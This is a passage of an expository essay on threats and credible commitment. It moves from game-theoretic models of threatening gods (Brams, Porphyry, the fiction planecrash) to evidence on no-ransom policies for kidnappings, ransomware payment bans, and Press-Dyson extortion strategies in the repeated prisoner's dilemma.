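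An outsider can get round this. In another scheme, the players sell a security that pays its holder whatever the players would have wasted. A clash in the base game wastes 22, the sum of the two losses. If an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance of a clash, the security is worth 2.2 to him, and each player can take half of that in advance. If the players' tokens then produce a clash, the threatener pays the outsider 2 and the target pays him 20, instead of anyone doing harm. Both players therefore have the same reasons to avoid a clash as before. Whatever happens, each is 1.1 better off than it would have been without the security.

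The price must not depend on commitments the players make before the sale, since they could then raise it by making a clash more likely. The outsider must not be able to influence how the players act, because he gains if they clash. The target still loses almost 19 if both sides have committed to standing firm.

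## Threats against gods and other superior beings

In a commitment race, a target that predicts the threatener will bind itself may give in because of what it knows. This problem should be worst for a target that foresees everything, as people have often supposed a god does. Yet threatening a god also seems absurd, as one ancient philosopher said.

### Egyptian spells and Porphyry's objection

Egyptians were threatening their gods more than four thousand years ago. According to one of the Pyramid Texts, spells carved inside royal tombs, any god who fails to help the dead king climb to the sky will receive no offerings. The spell attributes this threat to Magic, not to the king. The Greek magical papyri, handbooks of spells from Roman Egypt, also contain threats against gods.

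In his *Letter to Anebo*, addressed to an Egyptian priest around 300 CE, the philosopher Porphyry complained about magicians who threatened to smash the heavens, reveal the secrets of Isis, stop the sacred boat and scatter the limbs of Osiris. He found it ridiculous that a human being, at the mercy of anyone he happens to meet, should try to frighten the Sun with threats he neither understood nor could carry out. Porphyry thought the gods would have to be as silly as small children to believe him.

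Porphyry's objection is partly about capability, since the magician can't smash the heavens. It is also about response, because Porphyry didn't think a god would give way to such talk. The threat's credibility is doubtful too, since a magician who could smash the heavens would probably not want to while living under them. The older threat to withhold offerings is stronger on capability, because people could stop making them.

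Iamblichus, a younger philosopher who defended ritual, gave several answers in *On the Mysteries* (VI.5–7), writing as an Egyptian priest. He said that some lesser powers in the world can't tell truth from falsehood or the possible from the impossible, so even an empty threat astonishes them. He also said that a practitioner who knows the secret symbols speaks with a rank above his own. He makes threats to show how much power he has through the gods, and does not mean to do everything he says. The spirits that guard the sacred things can't bear even to hear of harm to those things, because the order of the universe depends on keeping them safe. But Iamblichus said that nobody uses threats against the gods themselves.

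Iamblichus defended the spells by arguing that their threats are aimed at lesser powers, which give way because they understand too little. He agreed with Porphyry that a real god would not give way. Neither considered a human who could do the harm and had truly bound himself to do it. A god would foresee that refusing would bring the harm, and might then have a reason to give in.

### The paradox of omniscience

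In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), the American political scientist Steven Brams used game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would act differently from us. One of his results is that foresight can be a handicap, and his main example is the game of Chicken. The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and lists the being's rank first.

| | Human swerves | Human drives on |
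|---|---|---|
| Being swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Being drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the being can predict what the human will do and always chooses its best reply. If the human is going to swerve, the being drives on and the human gets 2. If the human is going to drive on, the being swerves, because swerving gets it 2 rather than 1, and the human gets 4. A human who knows this drives on, and the being has to swerve.

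To win this way against another person, a driver has to throw his steering wheel out of the window and make sure the other driver sees it. Against the being, he doesn't have to show anything, because it already knows what he will do. The same is true in the base game if the target is omniscient and always chooses its best reply. The threatener binds itself in secret, and the target knows this and pays 5 to avoid losing 20. A forum post, *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, goes further and treats blackmail itself as a game of Chicken.

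In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams considers a human playing against an omniscient being in the 78 essentially different games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, the human gets his best outcome because the being is omniscient, and the being does worse than he does. In two others, the being also does worse than the human, but the human gets only his second-best outcome. Both players would prefer another outcome in those two games, but they can't reach it if the being is omniscient and the human knows this. A colleague suggested to Brams that the loss was simply a consequence of knowing the future.

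Driving on can be the human's better choice even if the being sometimes predicts wrongly. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) gives a method for analyzing a predictor who is right with probability *p*. If we treat the ranks in Chicken as ordinary payoffs, the human gets 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average by driving on and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) by swerving, so driving on is better whenever *p* is above one half. If a crash is worth −100 to the human instead of 1, he should drive on only if the being is right more than about 98% of the time, so a being with slightly worse foresight would be safer.

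Foresight is an advantage in other games. Brams and Kilgour apply their method to the Cuban missile crisis, with the United States as the predictor. They think American leaders preferred an air strike to a blockade if the Soviets were going to keep their missiles in Cuba, but a blockade if the Soviets were going to withdraw them.

| | United States blockades | United States attacks |
|---|---|---|
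| Soviet Union withdraws missiles | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Soviet Union keeps missiles | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

If the Americans predict correctly, the Soviets get 3 by withdrawing and 1 by keeping the missiles, so they withdraw. If the ranks are treated as payoffs, withdrawing is better for them whenever the Americans are right more than half the time. The American ranking is Brams and Kilgour's reading of what the participants said, and other analysts have seen the crisis as Chicken. The paradox arises in Chicken because the best reply to defiance there is to give way, whereas in this game it is to punish. When an omniscient being would rather punish defiance than give way, its threat is only a warning, and its foresight makes the warning effective.

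### Letting the players keep moving

Brams tried to rescue his superior being by changing the rules. In what he later called the theory of moves, the players start from some outcome, and either of them can change its choice. The other can then respond, and they take turns until the player whose turn it is prefers to stop, with only the final outcome determining their payoffs.

Suppose both drivers start by swerving, so each has 3. If the being switches to driving on, it has 4 and the human has 2. The human then switches too, which leaves both with 1, and the being does best to swerve and take 2. The human now has 4 and stops switching. The being can foresee this, so it stays with the original 3, and the human stays for the same reason. Brams calls (3, 3) a nonmyopic equilibrium, an outcome that neither player wants to leave after thinking several moves ahead.

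If the human starts by driving on while the being swerves, the being can switch to driving on as well. Both now have 1, and the human's best response is to swerve, which leaves the being with 4 and the human with 2. Driving on from the start has become a bad idea for the human, and the being's foresight does not hurt it.

This works only if the human can still swerve. If he has thrown away the steering wheel, the being's countermove causes a crash. Both players must also be able to survive passing through the outcome in which neither swerves, which is possible in a slow crisis but hardly in a collision. Brams and Kilgour observe that in 1962 neither side was eager to take an irreversible step, and that the Americans kept the option of an air strike open after starting the blockade. The remedy suits a situation like that, but it doesn't help a being whose opponent has bound himself, which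 is the case that matters for threats.

The philosopher Jeff Jordan makes a related objection in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023). He argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once, and that omniscience is not the only divine property that can be a liability in them. Brams had acknowledged that the being needed new rules to escape the paradox. He also described a second paradox, in which even the ability to keep moving may not help.

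The being has more protection if it has threat power. Brams and Marek Hessel, in *Threat Power in Sequential Games* (1984), said that a player has this power if it can endure an outcome that is bad for both sides better than its opponent can, when the two expect to play again. In Chicken, a being with threat power drives on every time, so a human gets 2 by swerving and only 1 by driving on. If the ranks are treated as payoffs, a crash leaves the being 1 worse off than swerving would. Each later round in which a human swerves brings it 4 instead of 2, so one such round is enough to make up for a crash.

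In *Superior Beings*, Brams connected this power with immortality. An immortal being always has later rounds to think about, like a chain store with no last town. But its reputation for carrying out threats works only on opponents who can still change their minds. If every human is already bound not to swerve, the being crashes every time and gets 1, when it could have had 2 by swerving.

### Whether a good God can be a player

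Some critics doubt that these games are about God at all. In *Belief in God*, Brams (1982) described a game in which God chooses whether to reveal himself and a person chooses whether to believe. God mainly wants the person to believe, but would also prefer to stay hidden. The person mainly wants the evidence to confirm his belief or disbelief, but would also prefer to believe.

| | Person believes | Person doesn't believe |
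|---|---|---|
| God reveals himself | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| God stays hidden | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |

God does better by staying hidden whether or not the person believes. The person can work this out, so he doesn't believe, and they end up at (2, 3), with God's payoff listed first, although both would prefer (3, 4). Omniscience doesn't help God, because no prediction would change his choice. If the person were omniscient instead, God would reveal himself, knowing that the person would foresee it and believe. As in Chicken, a player gains when the other side can foresee its choice, but here both players gain.

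In *Game theory and belief in God*, the philosopher Paddy Jane McShane (2014) objected that a game between God and a human being can succeed as a model only if it drops the assumption that God is perfectly good. The difficulty is clear in the Belief Game, where God's favourite outcome is the person's second-worst. Vierling-Claassen (2008), in a favourable review of *Superior Beings*, thought it worth finding out what preferences different faiths would assign to the players.

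Omniscience also causes problems. Open's *Playing with God*, a review of a later book by Brams, points out that Brams limits his being's omniscience and omnipotence from the start, and questions whether anyone could model a game with a fully omniscient player. Game theorists usually assume that each player knows the other's preferences, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The paradox needs some of this shared knowledge, because the human has to know that the being can foresee his choice. He may not be able to find this out by playing, since a being that swerves for him looks exactly like a timid mortal. Brams emphasised that people often couldn't tell from such games whether their opponent was superior.

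McShane's objection does not apply to the Egyptian gods, since nobody supposed that they were perfectly good. It isn't clear that goodness would protect a god from threats anyway. In a game of chicken, a god who cared about the other driver would have more reason to swerve, and someone could demand a favour from such a god by threatening to hurt himself, as Schelling's man on the porch does.

### Gods that ignore threats

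*Planecrash*, a work of online fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a co-author who writes as lintamande, has gods that can't be exploited by threats. It takes place in Golarion, a world borrowed from a role-playing game, where some people suffer in Hell forever after they die. Several gods could destroy the world, but none can gain anything by threatening to, because they all understand Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory. They make concessions only to someone who prefers destruction to the way things are, and they have ways of checking whether that preference is real.

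Keltham, a young man from another world, would rather destroy Golarion than leave it as it is, because of Hell. He eventually gains the power to destroy it and tells the gods that he will do so unless they change things. By the counterfactual test, this is a warning, because he would go ahead even if he knew the gods would ignore him. Nethys, the god of knowledge and magic, would also like the changes but doesn't want the world destroyed. The following payoffs, which are not from the story, illustrate the difference.

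| Outcome | Keltham | Nethys | Other gods |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stays as it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gods close Hell | 10 | 3 | −2 |
| World is destroyed | 2 | −20 | −20 |

If the gods refuse Keltham's demand to close Hell, he gains 2 by destroying the world and they lose 20. They lose only 2 by closing Hell, so they should agree. If Nethys made the same demand, he would lose 20 by carrying out the threat. He would make it only because he expected the other gods to give in, so they would refuse. Nethys would know this and not make the threat.

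In the story, the gods accept Keltham's terms. They close Hell, stop holding back technology and make some cheaper improvements to people's lives.

### Why Keltham leaves his distress alone

Keltham is miserable at the thought of killing everyone in Golarion. In *the meeting of their minds*, a late part of the story, he and a wizard named Carissa read each other's thoughts. He explains that he never tried to dull his misery because Pharasma, the goddess who rules Creation, might have seen doing so as a way to extort her.

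An agent whose preferences are all consistent would almost never change what it values. Suppose there is one chance in ten that Keltham will learn something that lowers the value of destruction, by his present standards, from 2 to −2. If he still felt his full distress, he would then change his mind. If he had dulled it so that destruction seemed 3 better than it was, he would carry on and lose 2. Dulling it therefore loses him 0.2 on average. In the other nine cases he does the same thing either way, so dulling it gains him nothing unless feeling less distress changes how somebody else behaves.

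That exception would make Pharasma suspicious. The original Keltham might have lost his nerve at the last moment, and he might have expected her to give in to a tougher version of himself, so that nobody would have to destroy anything. Suppose destruction was worth −1 to him and he raised that value to 2 by dulling his feelings. He would then be sincere in saying that he preferred destruction, but he would have changed his preference to get his way.

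This is a form of self-binding, like that of MacIntosh's agent, who acquires a preference for retaliation because of what it will achieve. The gods of *planecrash* treat such a preference as a threat by the earlier self who chose it. If they looked only at what someone wanted now, anyone who could change his own desires could extort them.

People are not consistent, and Keltham thinks his main reason for wanting to suffer less would probably have been that suffering is unpleasant. He still leaves the distress in place, because even a small chance of misleading Pharasma matters when the world is at stake. He doesn't deliberately brood on it, and he keeps looking for alternatives to destruction. Carissa is trying to save the world, so this restriction doesn't apply to her, and she dissolves her grief because it distracts her.

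Later, when magic has made him much wiser, Keltham learns to think about destruction without setting off the pain. This looks rather like dulling the pain, but he argues that he has kept the emotions as they were and will feel them again before the final decision, so they can still stop him. He also avoids repairing his mind in other ways, in case he becomes too different from the person who first chose the plan.

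It is hard to say how far back such an inquiry should go. On Frank's theory, people can feel indignation because it made others treat their ancestors better, though nobody chose it for that purpose. An indignant person will act on it today whatever its origin.

### Why Nethys can't act through Keltham

Nethys wants Keltham to succeed and could easily help, because he can see other versions of Golarion in which similar events have already happened. But if Keltham succeeded only because of Nethys, the other gods would regard him as Nethys's pawn and treat his demand as a threat from Nethys. They would refuse it even though Keltham himself was sincere.

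In Schelling's account, threateners gain by handing the decision to an agent with different incentives. The gods of *planecrash* defeat this tactic by asking who arranged for the agent to be there. If Keltham would have reached the same position without Nethys, ignoring him would not have prevented that, so they should bargain. If he wouldn't have, a known policy of ignoring him would have given Nethys no reason to send him.

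Nethys therefore limits himself to things the other major gods would approve of once they knew. He reduces the damage to bystanders and nudges Keltham towards being friendlier in the negotiation. He doesn't remove an obstacle until Keltham has shown that he could have overcome it alone.

Keltham wonders whether some distant and powerful being sent him to Golarion because this was the easiest way to stop something it disliked. If so, he may be a proxy after all, and it matters whether that being would also rather see Golarion destroyed than leave it alone. That would be much harder for the gods to check than Keltham's own feelings.

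### Foresight without surrender

Brams's being and the gods of *planecrash* can both foresee what people will do, but they fare differently because they use that ability differently. Brams's being predicts what the human will do and chooses its best response. The gods also consider what the human would have done if the gods were known to respond differently. In Chicken, a being with perfect foresight could follow either kind of policy, and a human who knew the policy would choose accordingly.

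| Being's policy | Human's payoff from driving on | Human's payoff from swerving | Result (being, human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the best reply | 4 | 2 | 2, 4 |
| Always drive on | 1 | 2 | 4, 2 |
| Do whatever the human does | 1 | 3 | 3, 3 |

Prediction makes the being exploitable only under the first policy, where it adjusts to whatever it foresees. Under the last policy, a human who plans to drive on can expect a crash, so he swerves. Foresight helps the being here, because it couldn't otherwise match the human's choice.

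The human has to know the policy and be able to act on it. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum discussion, includes the remark that even a rock resting on the gas pedal can beat an intelligent opponent at Chicken. A being that refuses to swerve for an ordinary rock crashes and deters nobody, so it should swerve unless somebody put the rock there because he expected it to swerve. The being therefore has to know why its opponent won't swerve, and the gods need the same kind of knowledge about Keltham.

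The being also makes threats under the second and third policies, since it would rather swerve than crash into a human who had ignored them. This looks different from what the human is doing only because of the being's power, or its reputation over many rounds.

### Misread motives and pre-emption

Gods that can foresee actions perfectly might still misjudge motives. With the payoffs above, the other gods lose 20 if they refuse a sincere Keltham and 2 if they agree. The difference of 18 is as much as they would save by deterring nine insincere demands of the same size. They can't count on those savings, because the first wrongful refusal ends the world.

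The other kind of mistake is to give in to someone who changed his desires on purpose. The god loses only 2 each time, but everyone learns that the method works. Refusing such a person is no safer than refusing a sincere one, because he will now carry out his threat. A god's refusal policy protects it only if people know about the policy and believe the god can detect the change before they change their desires. Otherwise the god loses 20, like any target that becomes obstinate too late.

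This suspicion also harms sincere people. Keltham continues to suffer and leaves his mind partly unrepaired to avoid being mistaken for an extortionist.

A powerful being can also stop the human before he becomes dangerous, an option that Brams's two-by-two games leave out. If the gods could have disarmed Keltham at a loss of 1, that would have been better for them than losing 2 by closing Hell. His sincerity would have given them more reason to disarm him, because ignoring him wouldn't have worked, whereas they could safely have ignored a threatener whom they had taught to expect refusal. Keltham can bargain only because he is difficult to stop.

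In the story, pre-empting him is difficult because he builds his weapons with a knowledge of physics that even the gods lack. These gods are therefore far from omniscient. Beings that foresaw everything could have chosen between pre-empting him and bargaining long before he was ready. If the gods could easily pre-empt the magicians in Porphyry's letter, the magicians were in a hopeless position even if they could have smashed the heavens.

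One reader of *planecrash* complained that its gods seem designed to make Yudkowsky's decision theory important, so what works in Golarion may not work elsewhere. The complaint is fair because the gods all reason in the same way, know this about each other, can examine a person's motives, and had settled on a compromise before Keltham arrived. A story can show that these assumptions are consistent and lead to the outcome described, but not that real agents would satisfy them. Brams's result depends just as much on its assumptions, since he defined his being as one that makes the best reply to whatever it foresees. He invited readers who disagreed with his definitions to propose their own.

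The assumption that all the gods reason alike may be the most fragile. Suppose one god followed causal decision theory and could close Hell without the others' help. A threatener who had made himself truly willing to destroy the world could take his demand to that god, who would treat his willingness as settled and give in. The other gods' policies of refusing would not have deterred him.

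## Whether refusing to pay reduces threats in practice

Unlike the gods of *planecrash*, a government that refuses to pay ransoms cannot be sure that kidnappers have heard of its policy, believe it and want a ransom. In models of kidnapping, whether the policy deters kidnappers depends heavily on these conditions.

### Selten's kidnapping game

*A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) describes a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. The kidnapper decides whether to kidnap anyone and how much to demand. The family then offers some amount up to the demand, and the kidnapper either releases the hostage for that amount or kills him. The police may catch the kidnapper in either case, and if they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back.

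Killing the hostage earns the kidnapper no money and worsens his punishment if he is caught. A purely rational kidnapper would accept any offer, so the family would offer nothing. Selten made the threat credible by adding a chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage against his own interest. This chance is zero if the family pays in full and rises with the shortfall, to a maximum of *a* if the family offers nothing.

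Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out Selten's solution and extend it. Let *W* be the family's loss if the hostage dies and *q* the chance of capture. The highest demand the family will meet in full is

*D* = *aW* / ((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)).

The kidnapper does best by demanding this much. Suppose *W* is 100, *a* is 1/4 and *q* is 1/5. He demands 25, and the family pays. If he demanded more, the family would offer less than he asked, and if he demanded more than about 42, it would offer nothing.

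The kidnapper keeps the 25 four times in five, so he collects 20 on average. If capture would leave him 50 worse off, his expected loss from capture is 10, and he gains 10 on average by kidnapping. If better policing doubles the chance of capture, *q*, to 2/5, the demand rises to 33, because the family is more likely to get its money back. The kidnapper still collects 20 on average, but his expected loss from capture is now also 20, so he gains nothing by kidnapping.

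Suppose that some families can't pay and the kidnapper can't tell which. At the original chance of capture, he loses at least 10 on average when he kidnaps someone whose family can't pay. If he keeps demanding 25, the break-even rule implies that kidnapping is worthwhile only if more than half of the families can pay. A hostage whose family can't pay then has a one in four chance of being killed.

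In Iqbal and colleagues' model, the chance of capture depends on whether the hostage lives. If killing him makes capture less likely, a kidnapper may have a rational motive to kill him even after the family has made an offer.

### When a pledge stops being believable

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself not to negotiate with terrorists. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) explain it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how often hostage-takings fail. The terrorists decide whether to attempt a hostage-taking. If they succeed, the government concedes or refuses.

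When a government pledges not to concede, it doesn't yet know whom the terrorists will capture. Suppose conceding always means a loss of 10, while refusing means a loss of 4 for most hostages but 30 for a group of schoolchildren. The government will keep its pledge in most cases but break it for the children. In 1974, Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom gunmen had seized at Maalot, despite its policy of not negotiating. The Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986.

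A government's pledge to refuse concessions may not deter terrorists if it makes even rare exceptions. For example, if terrorists gain 10 from a concession and lose 1 from a refusal, they break even by succeeding once in eleven attempts, so they still gain on average from threatening a government that refuses nine times out of ten.

Lapan and Sandler found that a pledge not to concede reliably prevents hostage-taking only if the terrorists believe it, nobody lacks relevant information, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and protection is good enough to defeat their attempts. Sandler and Arce think all these conditions are doubtful in practice. They suggest that a government might need to be bound by a constitutional amendment, or face a severe penalty for conceding, to keep its pledge.

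### Whether concessions invite more kidnappings

The American policy grew out of President Nixon's answer to a question about one case rather than an analysis of this kind. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces it to March 1973, when Palestinian terrorists took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and the terrorists killed the diplomats hours after hearing the news.

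Jenkins, who has advised families and companies on ransom negotiations, began studying the subject for the RAND Corporation in the 1970s. The early cases give some support to the idea that concessions invite further demands. In 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. After more kidnappings in 1970, it released 40 for the German ambassador and agreed to release 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina, guerrillas turned to companies, apparently because the government refused to concede and companies would pay. The companies' payments grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

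But Uruguay also refused, and kidnappings continued there, often for publicity. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins thinks this was mainly because governments destroyed the groups responsible, sometimes brutally.

Statistical studies have found a clearer effect. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, found that past concessions influenced later kidnappings more than any other factor they examined. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared countries grouped by how often they conceded. They wanted to test an American Treasury official's 2012 claim that hostage-takers preferred not to seize Americans or Britons because they knew they wouldn't get a ransom.

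The table, from figures that Jenkins reports, shows how often terrorists obtained concessions for hostages of different nationalities.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries thought to pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues modeled the number of kidnappings each month as a random count around an underlying rate, which could jump at dates estimated from the data. They estimated that concessions to terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

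They concluded that the United States and Britain had avoided an 87% increase in kidnappings of their citizens by refusing to pay. This estimate of what would otherwise have happened could be right even if Americans remained the most frequent victims. It also rests on a smaller difference in behaviour than the labels "refuser" and "payer" suggest. Terrorists obtained something in about one case in ten from the refusers and one in four from the payers, though the second figure may be too low if some payments were kept secret.

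The estimate may exaggerate the effect of concessions. When a terrorist group gains territory, it can capture more people and may also find it easier to win concessions. Kidnappings would then rise after concessions even if the concessions hadn't encouraged any of them. Jenkins adds that al-Qaeda's kidnappers operated in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. He considers the findings robust but wants a closer look at such circumstances.

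### Who gets taken and who comes home

Refusing to pay ransoms can protect a country's citizens only if kidnappers know their victims' nationality when they take them. Jenkins doubts that they usually do. Kidnappers often seize whoever is available, and criminal gangs may later sell their hostages to terrorists.

In the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, he found 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, an average of eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year missing) and 48 in the 2000s. He sees no clear pattern and no effect of the 1973 policy. But with so few cases each year, a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

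*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the American think tank New America, likewise found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken. Its database, compiled from public sources, covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. France and Britain had opposite reputations for paying but almost the same number of hostages. These totals are weak evidence about deterrence because they aren't adjusted for how many people from each country lived or travelled in dangerous places.

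Kidnappers also had reason to doubt the American policy. It applied only to the government, which let families and companies pay and didn't object when other governments released prisoners to free Americans. Jenkins says outsiders could easily see these distinctions as inconsistencies, and some terrorists thought even rescues and escapes were disguised deals. A kidnapper who expected money from a family might not care what the president had promised. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings.

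Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransoms fare worse. New America found that, among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union outside Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State murdered three of the four Americans it held in Syria, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages.

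These comparisons exaggerate the effect of refusing to pay, because jihadists were also more hostile to the United States. But hostility may not explain the whole difference, since a 2015 West Point study, which Jenkins discusses, noted that jihadists were hostile to France too, yet freed French hostages much more often than American ones. Nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages after capture rather than who was captured.

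The policy can also change how kidnappers use hostages. If they can't get a ransom for an American, they can still kill him in public, which attracts recruits and puts pressure on the governments of their other hostages.

France tried to become tougher in 2010, but the deaths that followed don't show what refusing to pay would have done on its own. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that change. However, France also began attempting more rescues, which led to several of these deaths, and it kept paying some ransoms.

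The two kinds of evidence need to be weighed together, as a rough calculation shows. New America found that 43% of American hostages had died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, against 19% of all Western hostages. Suppose that paying would cause 87% more kidnappings of Americans but lower the share who don't come home to 19%. For every 100 Americans taken under the present policy, 43 don't come home. If the government paid, kidnappers would take 187, and about 36 wouldn't come home.

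On these figures, refusing spares 87 people from captivity but leads to seven more deaths or disappearances. If paying reduced the share of hostages who die or disappear only to 25%, about 47 would be lost when ransoms were paid, and refusing would mean both fewer captives and fewer deaths or disappearances. The calculation leaves out what terrorists do with the money. Jenkins regards cutting off their funds as a separate reason to refuse, which would remain even if the policy deterred no kidnappings.

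### Italy's asset freeze

Families of kidnap victims usually want to pay the ransom, so a government that wants them to refuse has to stop them. In 1991, after criminal gangs had kidnapped hundreds of people over two decades, Italy required the authorities to freeze the assets of a victim's close family. Some magistrates had already done this at their own discretion. The law was meant to make threatening the family pointless by leaving it unable to pay.

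The freeze began only after a kidnapping, so it could protect a family only if the kidnappers expected it to work. They knew about the law but also knew relatives could borrow from friends or use money hidden abroad. A family could keep access to its money for a while by not reporting the kidnapping, which would also keep the case out of the statistics. Since kidnappers couldn't tell in advance which families would find a way round the freeze, all rich families remained possible targets.

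Experts disagree about whether restricting ransom payments reduces kidnapping. According to *Ransom Kidnapping* (2015), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics, limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may have unintended effects on deaths and on how long hostages are held. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia banned payments for a time with little apparent effect.

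Kidnappings almost disappeared from Italy in the years after 1991, but they had peaked in the late 1970s, so much of the decline came before the law. The police had also changed their methods, and politicians were under growing pressure to end the crime. The freeze may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

It's also unclear whether the freeze harmed hostages. Kidnappings were shorter on average under policies that discouraged families from paying, perhaps because kidnappers gave up sooner. In one terrible exception, kidnappers took the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini in 1997, held him for nearly eight months and cut off parts of his ears before his family paid.

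Changes in sentencing also affected how often hostages died. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012. They found that deaths became more common after Italy increased the punishment for kidnapping, and less common after it later increased the punishment for murder. If kidnapping alone brings a very long sentence, a kidnapper has less to lose by killing the hostage. In Selten's game, this corresponds to a smaller difference between the punishments for kidnappers who release their hostages and those who kill them. A comparison of death rates before and after the freeze therefore has to allow for changes in sentencing.

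### Bans on ransomware payments

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Many attackers also copy the files and threaten to publish them. In *To pay or not* (2019), Edward Cartwright, Julio Hernandez-Castro and Anna Cartwright adapted Selten's game and Lapan and Sandler's model to ransomware. They argued that one victim's payment can encourage attacks on others, which gives governments a reason to intervene.

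North Carolina banned ransom payments by state agencies and local governments in 2021. The law also forbids these bodies to communicate with an attacker who has encrypted their data and offers to decrypt it. Florida's 2022 ban covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, but doesn't forbid communication. It explicitly covers demands for money to prevent the publication of data, whereas North Carolina's wording is about encryption.

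A law against paying ransoms is more believable than a politician's pledge, because anyone can look it up and a frightened official can't cancel it overnight. But a ban can influence attackers only if they think about it before breaking in. Many search automatically for poorly protected computers, or buy stolen passwords from other criminals, and find out whose network they have entered only afterwards. By then they have done most of the work, and publishing stolen files takes almost no extra effort, so even a 1% chance of payment may justify sending a demand.

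North Carolina law forbade the state's schools to pay extortionists. In December 2024, someone stole student and staff records from PowerSchool, a private company whose software the schools used. The ban did not apply to PowerSchool, which paid for a promise to delete the data. The following May, extortionists sent new demands to North Carolina schools, apparently using records from the same theft.

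The British government went further in a January 2025 consultation, proposing to ban payments by all public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water companies. Government departments already had a policy of not paying. Other businesses would have to tell the authorities before paying, so officials could advise them and warn them if the money might go to a sanctioned group. In July 2025 the Home Office announced that it would go ahead, and said that nearly three-quarters of respondents had supported the ban.

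Attackers might respond by concentrating on private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas did. The notification rule would help the authorities see whether that was happening, but it would also give a company that wanted to pay quickly a reason to hide the attack. Payments can be hard to trace even without a ban. In 2019, the news organisation ProPublica reported that two American firms that advertised technical methods of recovering files had often paid the attackers instead.

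Attacks on hospitals would test whether a British ban on ransom payments was credible. In June 2024, an attack on Synnovis, which analyses blood for London hospitals, disrupted thousands of appointments and procedures. Synnovis did not pay. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. A government facing many such deaths would be under great pressure to make an exception, and attackers who expected one would have reason to choose hospitals.

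Available figures show that ransomware payments can fall without a similar fall in attacks. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects reports from banks and other financial firms, counted 1,512 incidents and $1.1 billion in payments in 2023. In 2024 it counted 1,476 incidents and $734 million in payments. Payments fell by a third and incidents by about 2%. These counts exclude attacks that no financial firm reported, and they don't separate organisations banned from paying from the rest.

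Coveware, which sells incident response and negotiation services to victims, has published a longer series, reporting that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. The company benefits from publicity about ransomware, and victims who hire a negotiator may not be typical. If 23% is roughly right for victims in general, attacks are still profitable as long as a failed one costs the attacker less than about 30% of what a successful one brings in. A failed automated attack probably costs much less.

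Payments have also declined for reasons unrelated to bans. Police have broken up some of the largest gangs, and better backups let victims restore their files. A victim with good backups has less to lose by refusing to pay for the decryption key, even if it has no policy against paying. But backups don't stop attackers from publishing stolen data, so attackers have reason to rely more on that threat.

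### Extortion in the laboratory

Researchers can observe targets' decisions more closely in experiments than through crime statistics. Many experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, each player might get 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can secure an unfair share of any gains by following a rule that uses only the result of the previous round.

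| Previous round | Chance that the extortionist cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortionist cooperated, opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Extortionist defected, opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against someone who always cooperates, the extortionist cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and gets about 3.73 points a round, while its opponent gets 1.91. Against someone who always defects, it soon defects every time, and both get 1. In the long run, whatever the opponent does, the extortionist's gain above 1 is three times the opponent's. An opponent who cares only about its own score therefore does best to cooperate every time and accept the smaller share.

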